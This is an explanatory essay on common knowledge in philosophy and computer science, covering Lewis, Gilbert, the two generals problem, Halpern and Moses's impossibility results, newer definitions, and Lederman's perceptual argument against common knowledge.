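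Vromen's alternative treats each reason as an object that players can combine with others. If Cathy has a reason s to believe that A implies F, and a reason r to believe A, they combine into s · r, a reason to believe F. "A indicates F to Cathy" then means only that she has some reason to believe that A implies F. This explains Lewis's "thereby", because r, her reason to believe A, is part of her reason to believe F.

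Detachment and attribution become theorems in this logic, so shared standards are the only assumption needed beyond Lewis's three conditions. The players need reasons to believe that two claims together imply their conjunction, that implication carries over from one step to the next, and that other players can combine their reasons in the same way. They don't need a reason to believe every logical truth, so an infinite series of reasons doesn't require logical omniscience. This makes Lewis's reply much stronger than one that relies on the standard model. Vromen (2026) reports in *Lewis on common knowledge* that he has formalised these results in the proof checker Lean 4. He also used it to verify counterexamples to Giacomo Sillari's rival reconstruction, which is based on possible worlds.

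His definition of indication may still be too broad. Suppose Cathy has reason to believe both F and the logical truth that if F holds, then A implies F. She can combine these into a reason to believe that A implies F, so A indicates F to her even if A is irrelevant to F. Vromen's logic doesn't require her to have a reason to believe that logical truth, so the problem doesn't arise for every player, but it would arise for one who was good at logic.

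All these versions keep Lewis's requirement that a single basis support every level. Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, argues that such a basis is sufficient but not necessary, because a player could have a different true reason at each level. But a player with a separate reason for each level may have no way to combine them into a reason to believe the whole series, which was also Ann and Bob's problem when the boat was on the open sea. Instead of simply dropping the requirement, Namachivayam solves this problem with a fixed point, as Barwise does, so that when something can become common knowledge, everyone can also come to know that it can.

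### From reasons to beliefs

Lewis's series is weaker than the traditional one. Even if the cook is joking and F is false, his announcement can meet all three conditions and give the diners reason to believe F at every level. And even when F is true, a diner can have reason to believe something without ever believing it.

Lewis thought that people come to believe what they have reason to believe if they are rational enough, and that higher levels demand more. To believe that Jennifer believes F, Cathy needs reason to think that Jennifer has reason to believe F and is rational enough to have drawn that conclusion. At the next level, Cathy needs a view about Jennifer's view of Mark's rationality. Actual beliefs therefore stop after a few levels, while the reasons for belief continue. How many levels people reach is a question for experiments. Vromen suggests that his logic may help to explain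 why beliefs stop, because the combined reasons get more complex at every level, even though each new step is simple.

Cubitt and Sugden found that for the beliefs to continue as well, every diner would have to believe everything she had reason to believe. The announcement would also have to be a basis for common knowledge that all the diners reason this way. Cubitt and Sugden accepted that this is unrealistic and that Lewis didn't intend it.

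If we replace "has reason to believe" with "knows" throughout Lewis's conditions, they imply common knowledge in the traditional sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. The proof assumes that a player knows everything that follows from what she knows, though it doesn't assume introspection. So a finite basis can produce the traditional series only for logically omniscient players, and for ordinary people it produces reasons that they may never act on. In *Being realistic about common knowledge*, Paternotte (2011) argues more generally that every existing account is either too strong for people with limited minds or too weak to describe their state. He proposes a version of Lewis's account that uses probabilities.

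The weakness is an advantage for some purposes. A player can have reason to believe a fact without ruling out that it is false. Bozdag and Roy use this to explain how a fact can be public among people who don't have common knowledge of it.

### Gilbert's smooth reasoners

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert attributes the infinite series of knowledge to imaginary people. She starts with a situation that real people can be in, such as two diners with a candle on the table between them. Both have normal senses and reasoning, and the concepts they need. Each sees the other, sees that the other is normal in these ways, sees the candle, and sees that both of them see it.

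Gilbert then pairs each diner with an imaginary "smooth reasoner", who perceives exactly what the diner perceives but has unlimited time, memory and reasoning ability. The smooth reasoners also perceive that they are all smooth reasoners, so each can work out every level of knowledge about the candle. Gilbert argues that they would reach the transfinite levels too, and she calls a fact "open*" to the diners if their smooth reasoners would know it at all these levels. The fact is common knowledge between the diners if it is open* to them and each diner knows this.

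This definition requires each diner to know only one thing, so a finite mind can easily meet it. But the encyclopedia notes that it implies the traditional series only if the diners themselves know everything that their smooth reasoners work out, and Gilbert doesn't explicitly claim that they do. The one thing is also strange for a diner to know, since few people have ever thought about beings with unlimited memory. Gilbert could reply that the diners know it less explicitly, as the sense that the candle is plainly there for both of them. If so, that sense explains what the diners do, and the reasoning of their imaginary counterparts adds nothing to the explanation.

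Lederman finds a similar idealisation in every systematic theory of public information he knows of, including those of Lewis, Harman and Barwise, though he thinks Gilbert comes closest to stating it outright. According to these theories, if a fact is public among some players, and it is also public that they are ideal reasoners, then they have common knowledge of the fact. Clark's objection doesn't apply to this claim, because ideal reasoners have unlimited capacity. The claim could still be false, but to refute it a critic would have to describe ideal reasoners who lack common knowledge of something plainly public among them.

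## Why sending messages may never produce common knowledge

Ideal reasoners can know infinitely many things at once, but they still have to learn them, most obviously by sending each other messages. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses proved that messages can't produce common knowledge if there is any doubt about whether they will arrive, or even about exactly when.

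### The two generals

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the best-known case in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. If both attack at the same time, they will win, but if only one attacks, it will lose. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn." On this night, the messenger always gets through.

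As in the electronic mail game, each delivery adds one level of knowledge but leaves the last sender unsure whether the message arrived. When A's message arrives, B knows A's plan, but A doesn't know that B knows. If B sends the messenger back with a confirmation, B doesn't know whether A received it until a confirmation from A arrives.

The diners at the barbecue needed only finitely many levels, but no finite number of deliveries is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose they plan to attack after five deliveries, and the plan guarantees that nobody ever attacks alone. Whoever sent the fifth message can't tell whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it had been lost. The other general would then have to attack too, without having received it, so four deliveries would have been enough. The same argument takes us from four to three, and so on down to none. But if no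 message arrives, B has never heard of the attack, so the plan can't work. The argument applies to any starting number. Yemini and Cohen published a proof of this kind in 1979.

Unlike the players in that game, the generals refuse to take any risk, so the proof needs no probabilities. If they accepted a small risk, A could send three messengers and attack at dawn regardless, while B would attack if at least one messenger arrived. If each messenger independently had a one in ten chance of failing, A would attack alone one time in a thousand.

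Halpern and Moses showed that the generals lack the common knowledge they need to attack together. Suppose again that they have a plan under which nobody attacks alone. Each general decides using only the information he has, so if A is attacking, he also attacks in every state he can't tell apart from the actual one. B attacks in all those states too, because nobody attacks alone. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and by the same reasoning so does B. This makes "both are attacking" a self-evident event. A self-evident event is common knowledge whenever it holds, so the generals can attack only if they have common knowledge that they are attacking.

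Two generals can't gain common knowledge of an attack through a messenger who may fail. Halpern and Moses proved that when messages are unreliable, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would also have become common knowledge with no messages arriving. For example, generals who share a clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, with or without a messenger. But if no message arrives, neither general attacks, so they can't have common knowledge of an attack. By the theorem, they can't have it after any number of deliveries either.

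Fagin and colleagues point out that even in a system where some finite level of knowledge is enough for common knowledge, the players can't reach that level through unreliable messages. So the generals' problem doesn't come from the list of levels being infinite.

### Certain delivery at an uncertain time

The same proof works for a perfectly reliable messenger if there is no limit on how long he may take. Even a strict limit may not be enough for common knowledge, as Gonczarowski and Moses show with a message that takes either one or two seconds.

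Suppose Ann owes Bob an answer and sends him the word "yes". They have common knowledge that her message will arrive one or two seconds after she sends it. But Bob doesn't know when she sent it, the message has no timestamp, and they have no other contact.

Bob knows the answer as soon as the message arrives. Ann can't see it arrive, so she has to wait the full two seconds before she knows that he knows. Bob knows she has to wait, but she may have sent the message only one second before it arrived, so he must wait another second to be sure that her two seconds are over. As far as Ann knows, the message may have taken two seconds, in which case Bob waits until three seconds after she sent it. She therefore has to wait until then to be sure that his wait is over.

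| What they know | Earliest moment |
| --- | --- |
| Bob knows the answer | when the message arrives |
| Ann knows that Bob knows | 2 seconds after she sends it |
| Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows | 1 second after it arrives |
| Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows | 3 seconds after she sends it |
| Bob knows what the row above states | 2 seconds after it arrives |
| Ann knows what the row above states | 4 seconds after she sends it |

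Each additional "Ann knows that Bob knows" takes another second, and k of them take k + 1 seconds from when the message is sent. Common knowledge requires k of them for every k, so Ann and Bob never reach it.

The extra second at each step is the difference between the slowest and the fastest delivery. If the two possible delivery times differed by only a nanosecond, Ann and Bob would gain a billion pairs every second, but they would still never have all of them.

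### Everyone must learn at the same instant

Ann and Bob fail for a more general reason. Whenever F is common knowledge, every player knows that it is, so they must all learn this at the same instant. F can therefore become common knowledge only if all the players get new information at exactly the same time.

To turn this into a proof, we need to add time to the model. A history is a complete course of events, and a state is now one moment in one history. A player who can't tell the exact time may be unable to tell apart two moments, as well as two histories.

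Suppose Ann and Bob exchange as many messages as they like. In the actual history, Ann's messages each take two seconds to arrive and Bob's each take one. In another possible history, everything on Ann's side happens one second later, including the ticks of her watch, and her messages take one second while Bob's take two. She sends each message a second later, but it travels a second faster, so Bob gets it at the same moment as in the actual history. His messages take a second longer, but her watch is also a second behind, so it shows the same time when they arrive. Neither of them would notice any difference.

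Suppose that F isn't common knowledge at noon in the actual history.

1. Ann can't tell noon in the actual history from one second past noon in the other history. She always knows whether F is common knowledge, so it can't be common knowledge at one of these moments and not at the other. F is therefore not common knowledge at one second past noon in the other history.
2. Bob can't tell one second past noon in the other history from one second past noon in the actual one. So F isn't common knowledge at one second past noon in the actual history either.

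We can repeat this for every later second, so F never becomes common knowledge.

Gonczarowski and Moses use this argument for two players. The original theorem covers groups of any size and any amount of uncertainty. It states that players who can never exactly coordinate their timing never gain common knowledge that they didn't have at the start. They can't lose common knowledge either.

Ann and Bob can gain common knowledge only if they can work out one of the delays. For example, suppose messages take equally long in both directions and Bob replies at once. If Ann gets his reply two seconds after sending her message, each message must have taken exactly one second. The proof relies on uncertainty about the delay, so it no longer applies.

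Halpern and Moses accepted that their theorem applies to people too. When the cook tells the diners that someone is messy, each diner takes a slightly different amount of time to hear and understand him. If we take these differences into account, his announcement never becomes common knowledge, and neither does the student's remark that Peter will be late. We could say earlier that it did because we assumed everyone took in the words at the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses add that none of the new ideas raised in an online meeting would be common knowledge when the meeting ended, and that two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal wouldn't have common knowledge of the deal.

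Economists came to call this the Halpern–Moses problem, or paradox. People make agreements and coordinate their actions, which supposedly requires common knowledge, but according to the theorem they can never acquire it.

### Shared clocks and known delays

If it were common knowledge that messages take exactly two seconds, Ann's answer would become common knowledge two seconds after she sent it. She would know that Bob was receiving it at that moment, and he would know that she knew.

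The other solution is to leave the delivery time uncertain but give Ann and Bob the same clock. If Ann writes "sent at 12:00:00" in her message, both of them know at 12:00:02 that it has arrived. Ann still doesn't know whether it took one second or two, but this no longer matters, because they reach 12:00:02 together.

Both solutions rely on common knowledge that Ann and Bob already have, either of the exact delay or of the shared clock and the longest possible delay. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only adding to the common knowledge that players start with. Computers can start with a good deal of common knowledge because their designers can build it in. It is harder to see how people would get theirs. Drivers, for example, seem to have common knowledge that a red light means stop, even though they learned this at different times.

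The clocks must also agree exactly. If Ann's and Bob's clocks could differ by up to a second, her message would certainly have arrived by the time either clock showed 12:00:03, but the clocks might show that time at different moments. Halpern and Moses defined timestamped common knowledge for such cases. Ann knows at 12:00:03 on her clock that Bob knows the answer at 12:00:03 on his, and so on through all the levels. If the clocks agree exactly, this is the same as ordinary common knowledge.

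### Ignoring small differences in time

Fagin and colleagues suggest that we can often avoid the problem by measuring time less finely. If the smallest unit of time in our model is a minute, diners who hear the cook milliseconds apart count as hearing him at the same time, and his announcement does become common knowledge. They consider a coarse model good enough if a more detailed one would give the same answer to the question we are asking.

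In the barbecue puzzle, for instance, we want to know whether the right diners wipe their faces. Each diner can follow the rule that if they see k messy faces and nobody has moved at the first k rings, they wipe their own face at the next ring. This works even if each diner takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear the bell, as long as nobody sees another diner move before deciding what to do. The coarse model therefore gives the right answer to this question. But it also wrongly implies that the diners could all wipe their faces at exactly the same instant.

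Halpern and Moses also discuss when players can safely act as if they had common knowledge. Ann could assume common knowledge as soon as she sent her message, and Bob could assume it as soon as he received the message. Ann's assumption would be false for up to two seconds, since Bob wouldn't yet know her answer. Shared databases have a similar problem. Different sites record the same transaction at slightly different times, so their records conflict until all of them have recorded it. Actions based on the records during this "window of vulnerability" may be badly coordinated.

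Gonczarowski and Moses find this approach imprecise, because it is unclear how far we can take it. They point to work by other economists in which small doubts about timing have surprising effects on what people learn and how they coordinate. Someone who relies on a coarse model must therefore check each time that the omitted details don't matter.

### Common knowledge within a time limit

People often don't need to act at exactly the same instant. Suppose the generals only had to attack within two hours of each other, and the messenger was certain to arrive within two hours. General A could send the message and attack immediately, and B could attack when he received it.

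Halpern and Moses defined a weaker form of common knowledge for this kind of coordination. Choose a time limit ε. Everyone knows F within the limit, written E^ε(F), if there is an interval of length ε, including the present moment, during which each player knows F at some point. Time-limited common knowledge of F is then the largest solution of

X = E^ε(F ∩ X).

This is the fixed-point definition of common knowledge with E^ε in place of E. If the limit is two seconds, Ann and Bob have time-limited common knowledge of her answer as soon as she sends it. She already knows it, he will know it within two seconds, and both know that her messages always reach him within that time.

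If messages are certain to arrive but could take any length of time, no time limit is long enough to cover every possible delay. Players can then have only eventual common knowledge, which we get by replacing E^ε(F) with "each player knows F at some point in this history". They need this kind of knowledge if the only requirement is that when one of them acts, the others do so sooner or later.

Neither notion has all the useful properties of ordinary common knowledge. If a light goes out, a player can know that it is on and, a second later, know that it is off. Everyone may then know within the time limit that the light is on and also know within the limit that it is off. Whether players have time-limited common knowledge now can also depend on what they will learn later.

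Neither notion helps the original generals, whose messenger may never arrive. They can't even guarantee that if one of them attacks, the other will eventually attack too. Suppose that by luck the messenger survives every trip and the generals keep exchanging confirmations forever. Then they eventually reach every finite level, so it is true from the start that everyone will eventually know that everyone will eventually know, for any number of repetitions. But they still don't have eventual common knowledge of the plan, because unreliable messages can't produce it unless it would also arise if every message failed. So the infinite list of levels and the fixed point are again not equivalent.

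Time-limited common knowledge can, however, arise when a message fails to arrive. Suppose Ann and Bob share a clock, and each sends the other "OK" every second until an expected "OK" doesn't arrive. If one of Ann's messages gets lost, Bob stops sending, and Ann notices a second later. It then becomes common knowledge, within a limit of one second, that a message has failed.

### Each player at her own moment

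Gonczarowski and Moses returned to the problem in 2024 with a new definition that keeps the infinite series of levels but no longer requires all the players to have their knowledge at the same time.

First, we choose an event for each player that she always knows is happening when it happens. For Ann this could be sending "yes", and for Bob it could be receiving "yes". We then replace "everyone knows F" with a new condition, which we can write E\*(F): each player's event happens at some point in this history, and whenever it does, that player knows F. Common knowledge in the new sense is the intersection of all the levels, as before:

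C\*(F) = E\*(F) ∩ E\*(E\*(F)) ∩ E\*(E\*(E\*(F))) ∩ …

For Ann and Bob, this means that when Ann sends the message, she knows that Bob will know, when he receives it, that she knew F when she sent it, and so on without end.

In the example of the message that takes one or two seconds, let F be the fact that Ann sends "yes" at some point in this history. If F is true, Ann knows it as she sends the message. The message is certain to arrive, and Bob knows F as he receives it. So F implies E\*(F). Applying E\* to both sides shows that E\*(F) implies E\*(E\*(F)), so F also implies the second level. Repeating this step gives every level. F is therefore common knowledge between Ann as she sends the message and Bob as he receives it.

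This proof does not depend on the length of the delay. Gonczarowski and Moses also consider a carrier pigeon that takes seven or eight hours to fly from one city to another. If pigeons always arrive, the note is common knowledge between the sender as she releases the bird and the receiver as it lands.

In a static setting, the new definition agrees with the traditional one. If a history lasts for a single moment and each player's event is one that always holds, such as being in some state or other, then "whenever her event happens, she knows F" just means that she knows F. So E\* is the same as E, and C\* is the same as C. Narrower events make the new condition stricter, because it also requires those events to happen. So no choice of events can make a fact common knowledge in the new sense when it isn't in the old one.

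### What the new definition allows

Some consequences of common knowledge still hold after the change. Gonczarowski and Moses proved a version of Aumann's theorem about disagreement. Suppose Ann and Bob start with the same probabilities. If their revised probabilities for some claim are common knowledge between Ann at one event and Bob at another, and each event happens at most once, then the revised probabilities must be equal.

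The claim must stay true or stay false throughout the history, like a claim about how much oil is under a field. Suppose Ann sends Bob a message on a rainy Monday and he gets it on a sunny Tuesday. Ann is certain when she sends it that the claim "it is raining today" is true, and Bob is certain when he receives it that the claim is false. Their probabilities of 1 and 0 can be common knowledge between them in the new sense, but they aren't disagreeing, because they mean different days by "today".

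The new definition also identifies what some coordinated plans need. Suppose the generals want to attack at sundown, and each must start preparing at least an hour earlier. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends a messenger, who is certain to arrive in one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, though both can recognise sundown. They don't have common knowledge of the conditions in the traditional sense before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. But the first general can safely prepare when she sends the messenger, and the second when the messenger arrives. Under the new definition, the conditions are common knowledge at those two moments.

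Under the new definition, unreliable messages can still prevent common knowledge. The fact that Ann has sent a message is common knowledge between her as she sends it and Bob as he receives it only if, in every relevant history, both events happen or neither does. Gonczarowski and Moses call this co-occurrence. If the pigeon might be lost, Ann can't know as she releases it that Bob will ever receive the note. Gonczarowski and Moses consider it a strength of the definition that it rules out common knowledge here, because common knowledge should not arise in cases such as the electronic mail game, where its consequences don't occur either.

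### Knowing when one acts

In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) independently arrived at a similar idea while studying teamwork. Many earlier writers had argued that people can act together only if they have common belief about what each will do. Friedenberg and Halpern offer a counterexample about two more generals, Y and Z.

General Y is too weak to defeat the enemy alone and has to move on. She sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to explain them to General Z, who will arrive at noon the next day knowing nothing about the enemy. At 11:30 that morning, Y hears a false report that the enemy has captured Z. But Z arrives at noon, learns about the traps, and attacks. The traps stop the enemy from escaping. The two have surely defeated the enemy together, although they never had common belief that they would. Before noon Z didn't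 know there was an enemy, and from 11:30 Y thought he would never arrive.

Each general needed to have the right beliefs when acting. A group has action-stamped common belief in F if each member believes F whenever she acts as part of the plan, believes at those times that every member believes F whenever that member acts, and so on through all the levels. Friedenberg and Halpern take joint behaviour to require that anyone who acts believes that everyone will do their part. They prove that this requirement holds throughout a model exactly when the group has action-stamped common belief, throughout the model, that everyone will do their part.

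The proof starts by supposing that in every possible history, anyone who acts believes F. Then "anyone who acts believes F" is true in every history, so the players believe that too, and so on. Standard models make every logical truth common knowledge in the same way. The unlimited levels come from assuming that the requirement that anyone who acts believes F holds in every history, and someone who doubts that real teams have unlimited levels of belief can also doubt this assumption.

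The theory could still matter for how people design machines. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a rescue team that enters a collapsed building and strengthens its roof so that a robot can lift it off piece by piece. The team expects the robot within three hours, but it takes eight. By then the team may have given up on the robot, so there is no common belief in the plan. A robot programmed to require common belief would not help, although the roof is ready. One that required only action-stamped common belief would start work, because the rescuers had the right beliefs when they strengthened the roof.

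Action-stamped common belief is more permissive than C\* in two ways. It concerns belief, so the players can be wrong, and it places no condition on a player who never acts. Suppose Ann sends Bob a note by a pigeon that may get lost, and Bob will act only if the note arrives. Ann believes that she has sent it when she acts, and Bob believes so if he acts. So they have action-stamped common belief that she sent it, even if it never arrives. By Gonczarowski and Moses's definition, they don't have common knowledge of this, because Bob might never receive the note. But they don't have action-stamped common belief that Bob will act, since Ann isn't sure that he will.

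### Whether the definition is at fault

The traditional definition of common knowledge doesn't mention time. It requires simultaneity only when we apply it separately at each moment, so that "everyone knows that everyone knows" means that everyone knows now that everyone knows now. Gonczarowski and Moses argue that this requirement is unintended. They seem to be right that the problem lies in how theorists extended the definition to time, because their own extension agrees with the traditional definition in static settings and doesn't require simultaneity.

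The usual extension is still appropriate for some purposes. Gray's generals had to attack at exactly the same time, which does require common knowledge at a single moment. If their clocks and messages are even slightly uncertain, they can't guarantee a simultaneous attack, and it would be wrong to define common knowledge so that they could. But hardly anything people do together requires such precision. The theorem therefore shows that people can't achieve perfect simultaneity, which is much less surprising than the claim that they can't make agreements.

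A drawback of the new definition is that it no longer gives a single answer to when something becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses offer two answers. We can treat common knowledge as a feature of the whole history, which has no date, or we can say that it begins for each player at her own moment. Neither fits well with the everyday idea of a fact being out in the open. While the pigeon is in the air, Bob doesn't know that Ann has written to him, and nobody would call her message public between them. But it is already true of that history that her message is common knowledge between Ann as she sends it and Bob as he receives it. The new definition therefore explains coordination at different times better than it explains what makes a fact public between people at any one time.

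## Why looking at the same thing may not produce it either

Messages fail to produce common knowledge when players can't tell exactly how long delivery takes. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman argues that looking at the same thing doesn't produce it either, because things look slightly different to different people. If two friends on a walk come across a street carnival, neither has to wait for news of it and each can see the other looking, but by this argument they still lack common knowledge of the carnival. Gonczarowski and Moses's new definition doesn't avoid this conclusion, because it agrees with the traditional one in static settings like this.

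Lederman argues against the claim that players have common knowledge of whatever is public among them, provided it is also public that they are ideal reasoners. We can call this claim the ideal-reasoner principle.

### The game show

Roman and Columba are contestants on a game show. Both are ideal reasoners, and both learned this from a credible public announcement. Each has a button to press and can clearly see the other's face and the middle of the stage. The hosts first put a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast there, then replace it with a boat picked at random from a collection of various sizes.

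If both players press and the new mast is taller than the toy's, each wins $1,000. If both press and it isn't taller, each pays $100. A player who presses alone pays $100 regardless of the masts' heights. Today the new mast is 300 cm tall, three times the height of the toy's.

Lederman argues that Roman and Columba don't have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though it is hard to imagine a clearer case of public information.

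### The premises

The argument has three premises. In each, "for all she knows, the mast is 291 cm tall" means she doesn't know that it isn't.

- **Closure.** If a player knows some relevant facts, and another relevant fact follows from them by logic, the player knows that fact too.
- **No known illusion.** If the mast looks r cm tall to a player, then for all that player knows, it is r cm tall.
- **Ignorance.** If the mast looks r cm tall to a player, then for all that player knows, it looks 0.97r cm tall to the other.

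It is already public that the players are ideal reasoners, and closure is part of being one. Before the game, the hosts consult experts on perception and publicly teach the players the other two premises. All three premises are therefore public, so they are common knowledge according to the ideal-reasoner principle.

The figure of 0.97 comes from how well people judge heights. Lederman supposes that when two masts differ by 3%, people can say which is taller 80% of the time. Being right 80% of the time isn't enough for knowledge, just as nobody knows that a coin weighted 80% towards heads will land heads. So if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it is 3% shorter, or 291 cm. If it is 291 cm tall, it may look that tall to Columba, so for all Roman knows, it looks 291 cm tall to her.

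The ignorance premise assumes that we can compare how tall the mast looks to two people, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument as resting on the "interpersonal incomparability of mental states". Lederman offers alternatives for readers who doubt that such comparisons are possible. For example, the players could write down their best estimates of the mast's height in whole centimetres. If Roman writes 300, then for all he knows, Columba has written 299. The argument then goes down one centimetre at a time and takes 200 steps to reach 100.

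### Thirty-seven steps

Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. By the ignorance premise, for all he knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. He knows that the premise applies to her too, so he knows that if it looks 291 cm tall to her, then for all she knows, it looks about 282 cm tall to him. So for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows, it looks about 282 cm tall to Roman.

Roman knows that it doesn't look 282 cm tall to him, but the step requires only that Columba might not know this. The next step relies on Roman knowing that Columba knows that the premise applies to him, and each further step relies on one more level of knowledge about the premise. After k steps, the height is 0.97ᵏ × 300 cm.

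| Steps | Height the mast may look, in cm | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | Roman |
| 1 | 291 | Columba |
| 2 | 282.3 | Roman |
| 3 | 273.8 | Columba |
| 10 | 221.2 | Roman |
| 20 | 163.1 | Roman |
| 36 | 100.2 | Roman |
| 37 | 97.2 | Columba |

The 37 steps show that Roman and Columba don't have level-37 mutual knowledge that the mast looks taller than 100 cm to Columba. The assumption of no known illusion adds one more level, because it implies that if the mast looked 97.2 cm tall to her, then for all she knew, it would be 97.2 cm tall. So mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm fails at level 38 or sooner, and the players don't have common knowledge of it. Since this fact is public among ideal reasoners, the ideal-reasoner principle is false.

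The exact percentage affects only the number of steps. Lederman cites one experiment in which people were 84% accurate about a difference of 4%, and another in which they were 75% accurate about a difference of roughly 2.3%. With these figures in place of 3%, the argument takes 27 or 48 steps. It would fail only if people could detect every difference, however small.

Lederman's proof that the players lack common knowledge of a height assumes that they have common knowledge of facts about eyesight. He doesn't believe that they have common knowledge of either. He takes the assumption from the principle he is attacking, and shows that the principle contradicts itself in this case.

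He also describes the argument as an elaboration of Halpern and Moses's basic idea that replaces small differences in time with small differences in how things look. Their proof uses models in which every player knows every logical truth, so a critic could blame the result on the models. Lederman's argument, however, uses only statements about what the players know, and it assumes very little about their ability to reason logically. For example, a player could know that the mast is tall without knowing that it is not the case that the mast isn't tall.

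### Uncertainty about other minds

The philosopher Timothy Williamson published an argument with a similar structure in 1992, but it concerned one person's knowledge of her own knowledge. Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, explains that on Williamson's view, knowledge requires a margin for error. To know something, a person must be right about it and must also avoid being wrong in very similar cases.

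Suppose Columba is alone with the mast and needs a margin of 3 cm. She can know that it is taller than 100 cm only if it is taller than 103 cm. To know that she knows this, she needs the same margin again, so the mast must be taller than 106 cm. Each further "she knows that" adds 3 cm. With a 300 cm mast she can have 66 levels of knowing, but the 67th would require a mast taller than 301 cm.

This contradicts positive introspection and also rules out common knowledge between two people. If Columba knows that Roman knows that she knows the mast is tall, then she knows that she knows it, because whatever Roman knows is true. So she can't have more levels of knowledge with Roman than she can have alone.

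Many philosophers reject the margin for error because they want to keep positive introspection. Some, including Dan Greco and Robert Stalnaker, have suggested in different ways that there is no real difference between knowing something and knowing that one knows it. Lederman's argument is compatible with this. Even if Roman's knowledge that the mast is tall is the same as his knowledge that he knows it, it isn't the same as Columba's knowledge that he knows it, because she might not know that Roman exists.

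We can check that the argument leaves introspection alone by building a small partition model. Let each state be a pair of heights, with the height the mast looks to Roman first and the height it looks to Columba second. We include every pair in which the smaller height is at least 97% of the larger. Each player knows exactly how tall the mast looks to himself or herself, and nothing more about how tall it looks to the other. The players' cells don't overlap, so both kinds of introspection hold at every state. But a path still leads downwards, as it did in the harbour:

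(300, 300) → (300, 291) → (282.3, 291) → (282.3, 273.8) → …

Roman can't tell the first state from the second, Columba can't tell the second from the third, and so on. Lederman's own model also includes the true height of the mast and the players' beliefs about it. In his model, the premises of the argument are all true, and it is common knowledge that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it.

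### From the mast to everything else

Lederman argues that the same problem arises when people recognize what something is, as the friends at the carnival did, rather than estimate a height. One slight change doesn't stop a carnival looking like a carnival, but enough slight changes can turn the appearance of one thing into that of another. If we vary the boat's width, curvature and height a little at each step, we eventually reach the appearance of a giant piece of canvas hanging from a pole. So Roman and Columba don't even have common knowledge that there is a sailboat on the stage. Small changes in pitch and volume can likewise turn spoken words into animal noises, so the argument also applies to announcements, such as the student's remark that Peter will be late.

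Lederman extends the argument to every fact by applying the same steps to Roman himself. For all Roman knows, he looks to Columba exactly as he is. If he does, then for all she knows, he is really a little greyer, shorter and lumpier than he looks. Repeating these steps eventually leads to a possibility in which he looks like a rock to her. In that case, for all she knows, he is a rock, and rocks don't know anything. So there is some level n at which the players lack mutual knowledge that Roman knows anything. Mutual knowledge of a fact at level n + 1 requires mutual knowledge at level n that Roman knows it, so the players have no mutual knowledge of any fact at level n + 1.

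The premises of this version include common knowledge of facts about eyesight and rocks, so they contradict its conclusion. This proves only that the premises can't all be true. Lederman therefore weakens them by assuming that the players have mutual knowledge of the premises only up to level k, where k is the number of steps it takes to reach the rock. The weakened premises are consistent, and they imply that the players have no mutual knowledge of anything at level k + 1.

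The standard partition model cannot represent this argument. Its players always know whatever holds in every state, so no state can contain a Roman who knows nothing. Someone who trusts the model will reject the conclusion, but only because the model is built on the assumption that everyone is a thinker.

A more natural objection is that Columba has other evidence about Roman. She has heard him speak, and she may remember meeting him. Lederman answers that even all her evidence leaves some small differences undetected. These would be smaller and more irregular than the ones psychologists measure for heights, but we could still link them into a series. He calls their existence plausible, but he has no experiments to cite for it. It is also less clear that a series of undetectable changes leads from a man in conversation to a rock than that one leads from 300 cm to 100 cm. The extension is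 therefore much weaker than the argument about the mast.

### What ordinary players know about perception

Lederman regards his argument as a reason to explore the hypothesis that nobody ever has common knowledge, not as a proof of it. The argument requires its premises to be public among the players, and he accepts that ordinary people seldom, if ever, share such information. Few people could say how large a difference in height they can detect, and fewer still have discussed it with everyone they meet.

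Not knowing about perception doesn't seem to help ordinary players, though. Each step of the argument needs a possibility that someone can't rule out. Even if Roman has never thought about how eyesight varies, he can't rule out that the mast looks 291 cm tall to Columba and that she can't rule out that it looks 282 cm tall to him. The hosts' lesson makes the argument easier to state, but to stop the steps, players would have to know more about each other than Roman and Columba do, and missing the lesson doesn't give them that knowledge.

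Belief differs from knowledge because people can believe things without good grounds. If Roman and Columba each take it for granted that everyone sees exactly what they see, and that everyone else takes this for granted too, they can have common belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Lederman's argument also has a version for belief, but it assumes that the players believe only what they are justified in believing. This assumption is reasonable for ideal reasoners but much less so for ordinary people, who may therefore have common beliefs that better-informed people would lack.

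### A gap in the steps

The philosopher Daniel Immerman rejects the ignorance premise. As Sbardolini summarises his reply, people sometimes know both that things look a certain way and that they couldn't look some other way. Such knowledge can leave a gap in the series of appearances, and one gap stops the argument because each step depends on the one before.

Suppose the show owns only two boats, with masts of 50 cm and 300 cm. From where the players stand, the 300 cm mast never looks shorter than 270 cm, and the 50 cm mast never looks taller than 60 cm. All of this is public. The steps then go from 300 cm to 291, 282.3 and 273.8, and stop there. The next step would be 265.6 cm, but neither mast can look that height, so a player to whom the mast looked 273.8 cm tall would know that it didn't look 265.6 cm tall to the other player. By the ideal-reasoner principle, the players have common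 knowledge of these facts about the boats, and can also have common knowledge that today's mast is taller than 100 cm.

Many everyday situations resemble this one. Diners choosing between soup and salad don't have to allow for a continuous range of dishes between the two. If gaps like this are widespread, as Immerman thinks, common knowledge could be widespread too.

But the reply has two limits. First, we can suppose that Lederman's hosts choose from boats of every height between 100 and 300 cm. The ideal-reasoner principle is supposed to hold necessarily, so it fails if even one such show is possible. The reply can therefore protect common knowledge in many situations without protecting the principle. Second, the reply works only if the players know about the gap at every level. They presumably learned which boats the show owns by looking or listening, and Lederman would apply his steps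 to that information as well.

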